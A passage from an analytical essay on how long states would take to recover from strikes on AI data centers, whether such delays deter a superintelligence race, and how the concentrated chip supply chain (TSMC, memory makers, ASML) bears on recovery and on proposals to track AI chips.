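t = T × log₂(1 + f / (1 − s))

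With T = 7 and f = 0.9, halving deliveries raises the recovery time from 6.5 to 10.4 months. The longer-term effect is more serious. After two years, the owner is still almost eight months behind its original path, and the delay never falls below seven months while deliveries stay at half the planned level.

The evidence on how owners react to attacks is mixed. Builders in the Gulf generally continued their AI projects after the attacks on Amazon, but Iran has left Fordow and Natanz in ruins, presumably in part because it expects another attack on anything it repairs. If so, the expectation of more bombing has had some of the effect of the maximal scenario without any further bombing. But Iran could not defend its airspace or threaten the United States with nuclear weapons. China and the United States would have more reason to think they could rebuild safely, and a government that believed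 it was close to superintelligence would have an unusually strong motive to try.

### When a short delay is enough

A delay of months can help an attacker a great deal in a close race. Suppose two countries' computing doubles every seven months, and one country is six months behind the other. If the country that is behind destroys 90 percent of the leader's chips and loses none of its own, it will have more computing than its rival for about seven months. If it had been a year behind, its lead would last less than three months. This calculation leaves out retaliation, and that omission is hard to justify because a country that has just lost most of its data centers has a strong reason to attack its rival's. If both sides lost the same share of their chips, the original leader would stay ahead.

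A few months might also be enough to negotiate, particularly if the attack convinced both governments that the danger was real. Delaney's six-month standard for a successful attack makes sense for that purpose. Hendrycks and Khoja want a delay of "some years", which is harder to achieve. According to the strike model's results, it would require destroying chip production as well as data centers, or attacking repeatedly. The time gained might also be less useful, because the attacked country would probably put what remained under military control and trust the attacker less, making it harder to agree on inspections or share safety research.

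Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly reply that the threat is meant to work without being carried out. A government only has to expect that going ahead would leave it worse off than holding back, even if an attack would not stop its project forever. A project that could lose tens of billions of dollars in hardware and start a war between nuclear powers might look unwise even if the chips could be replaced within a year. The weakness of this reply is that the harm would come largely from the war, which the attacker would suffer too. If superintelligence would bring lasting dominance, the prospect of reaching it a year late may not be much of a deterrent by itself.

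### The few suppliers of new chips

Fast recovery depends on unusually few companies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the sole maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

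By the formula above, if chip deliveries fell by 90 percent, the owner would take 23 months to recover from a 90 percent loss. With no deliveries, the owner would never recover. Recovery also depends on deliveries in the strike model. Attacking chip production becomes less effective over time, because a project that already has the chips it needs can continue without new ones. An early attack would do the most harm, but the attacker would then have the least evidence that the rival's AI was dangerous enough to justify it.

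The damage would affect almost everyone, because the same few companies supply phones, cars, hospitals and armed forces around the world, including the attacker's. Most of these companies are in countries that might not be part of the dispute.

Governments can use the same concentration without attacking anyone. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center and halting production wherever tracking fails. They consider this technically sufficient today, although they leave aside the legal and commercial obstacles. Tracking new chips would not find chips that owners had already hidden, and they regard finding those as the hardest part of enforcing an agreement once small numbers of chips become dangerous.

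Outside suppliers have less control over whether a state can replace centrifuges than over whether it can replace AI chips. If Kemp is right that nearly any state can build basic centrifuges, a government that loses its centrifuges can make more at home, slowly and perhaps in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently do this with frontier AI chips, because the factories are too large and complex to build covertly. A country with a steady supply of chips could replace a destroyed cluster in months, while one that lost access to the few chip suppliers might not replace it for many years.
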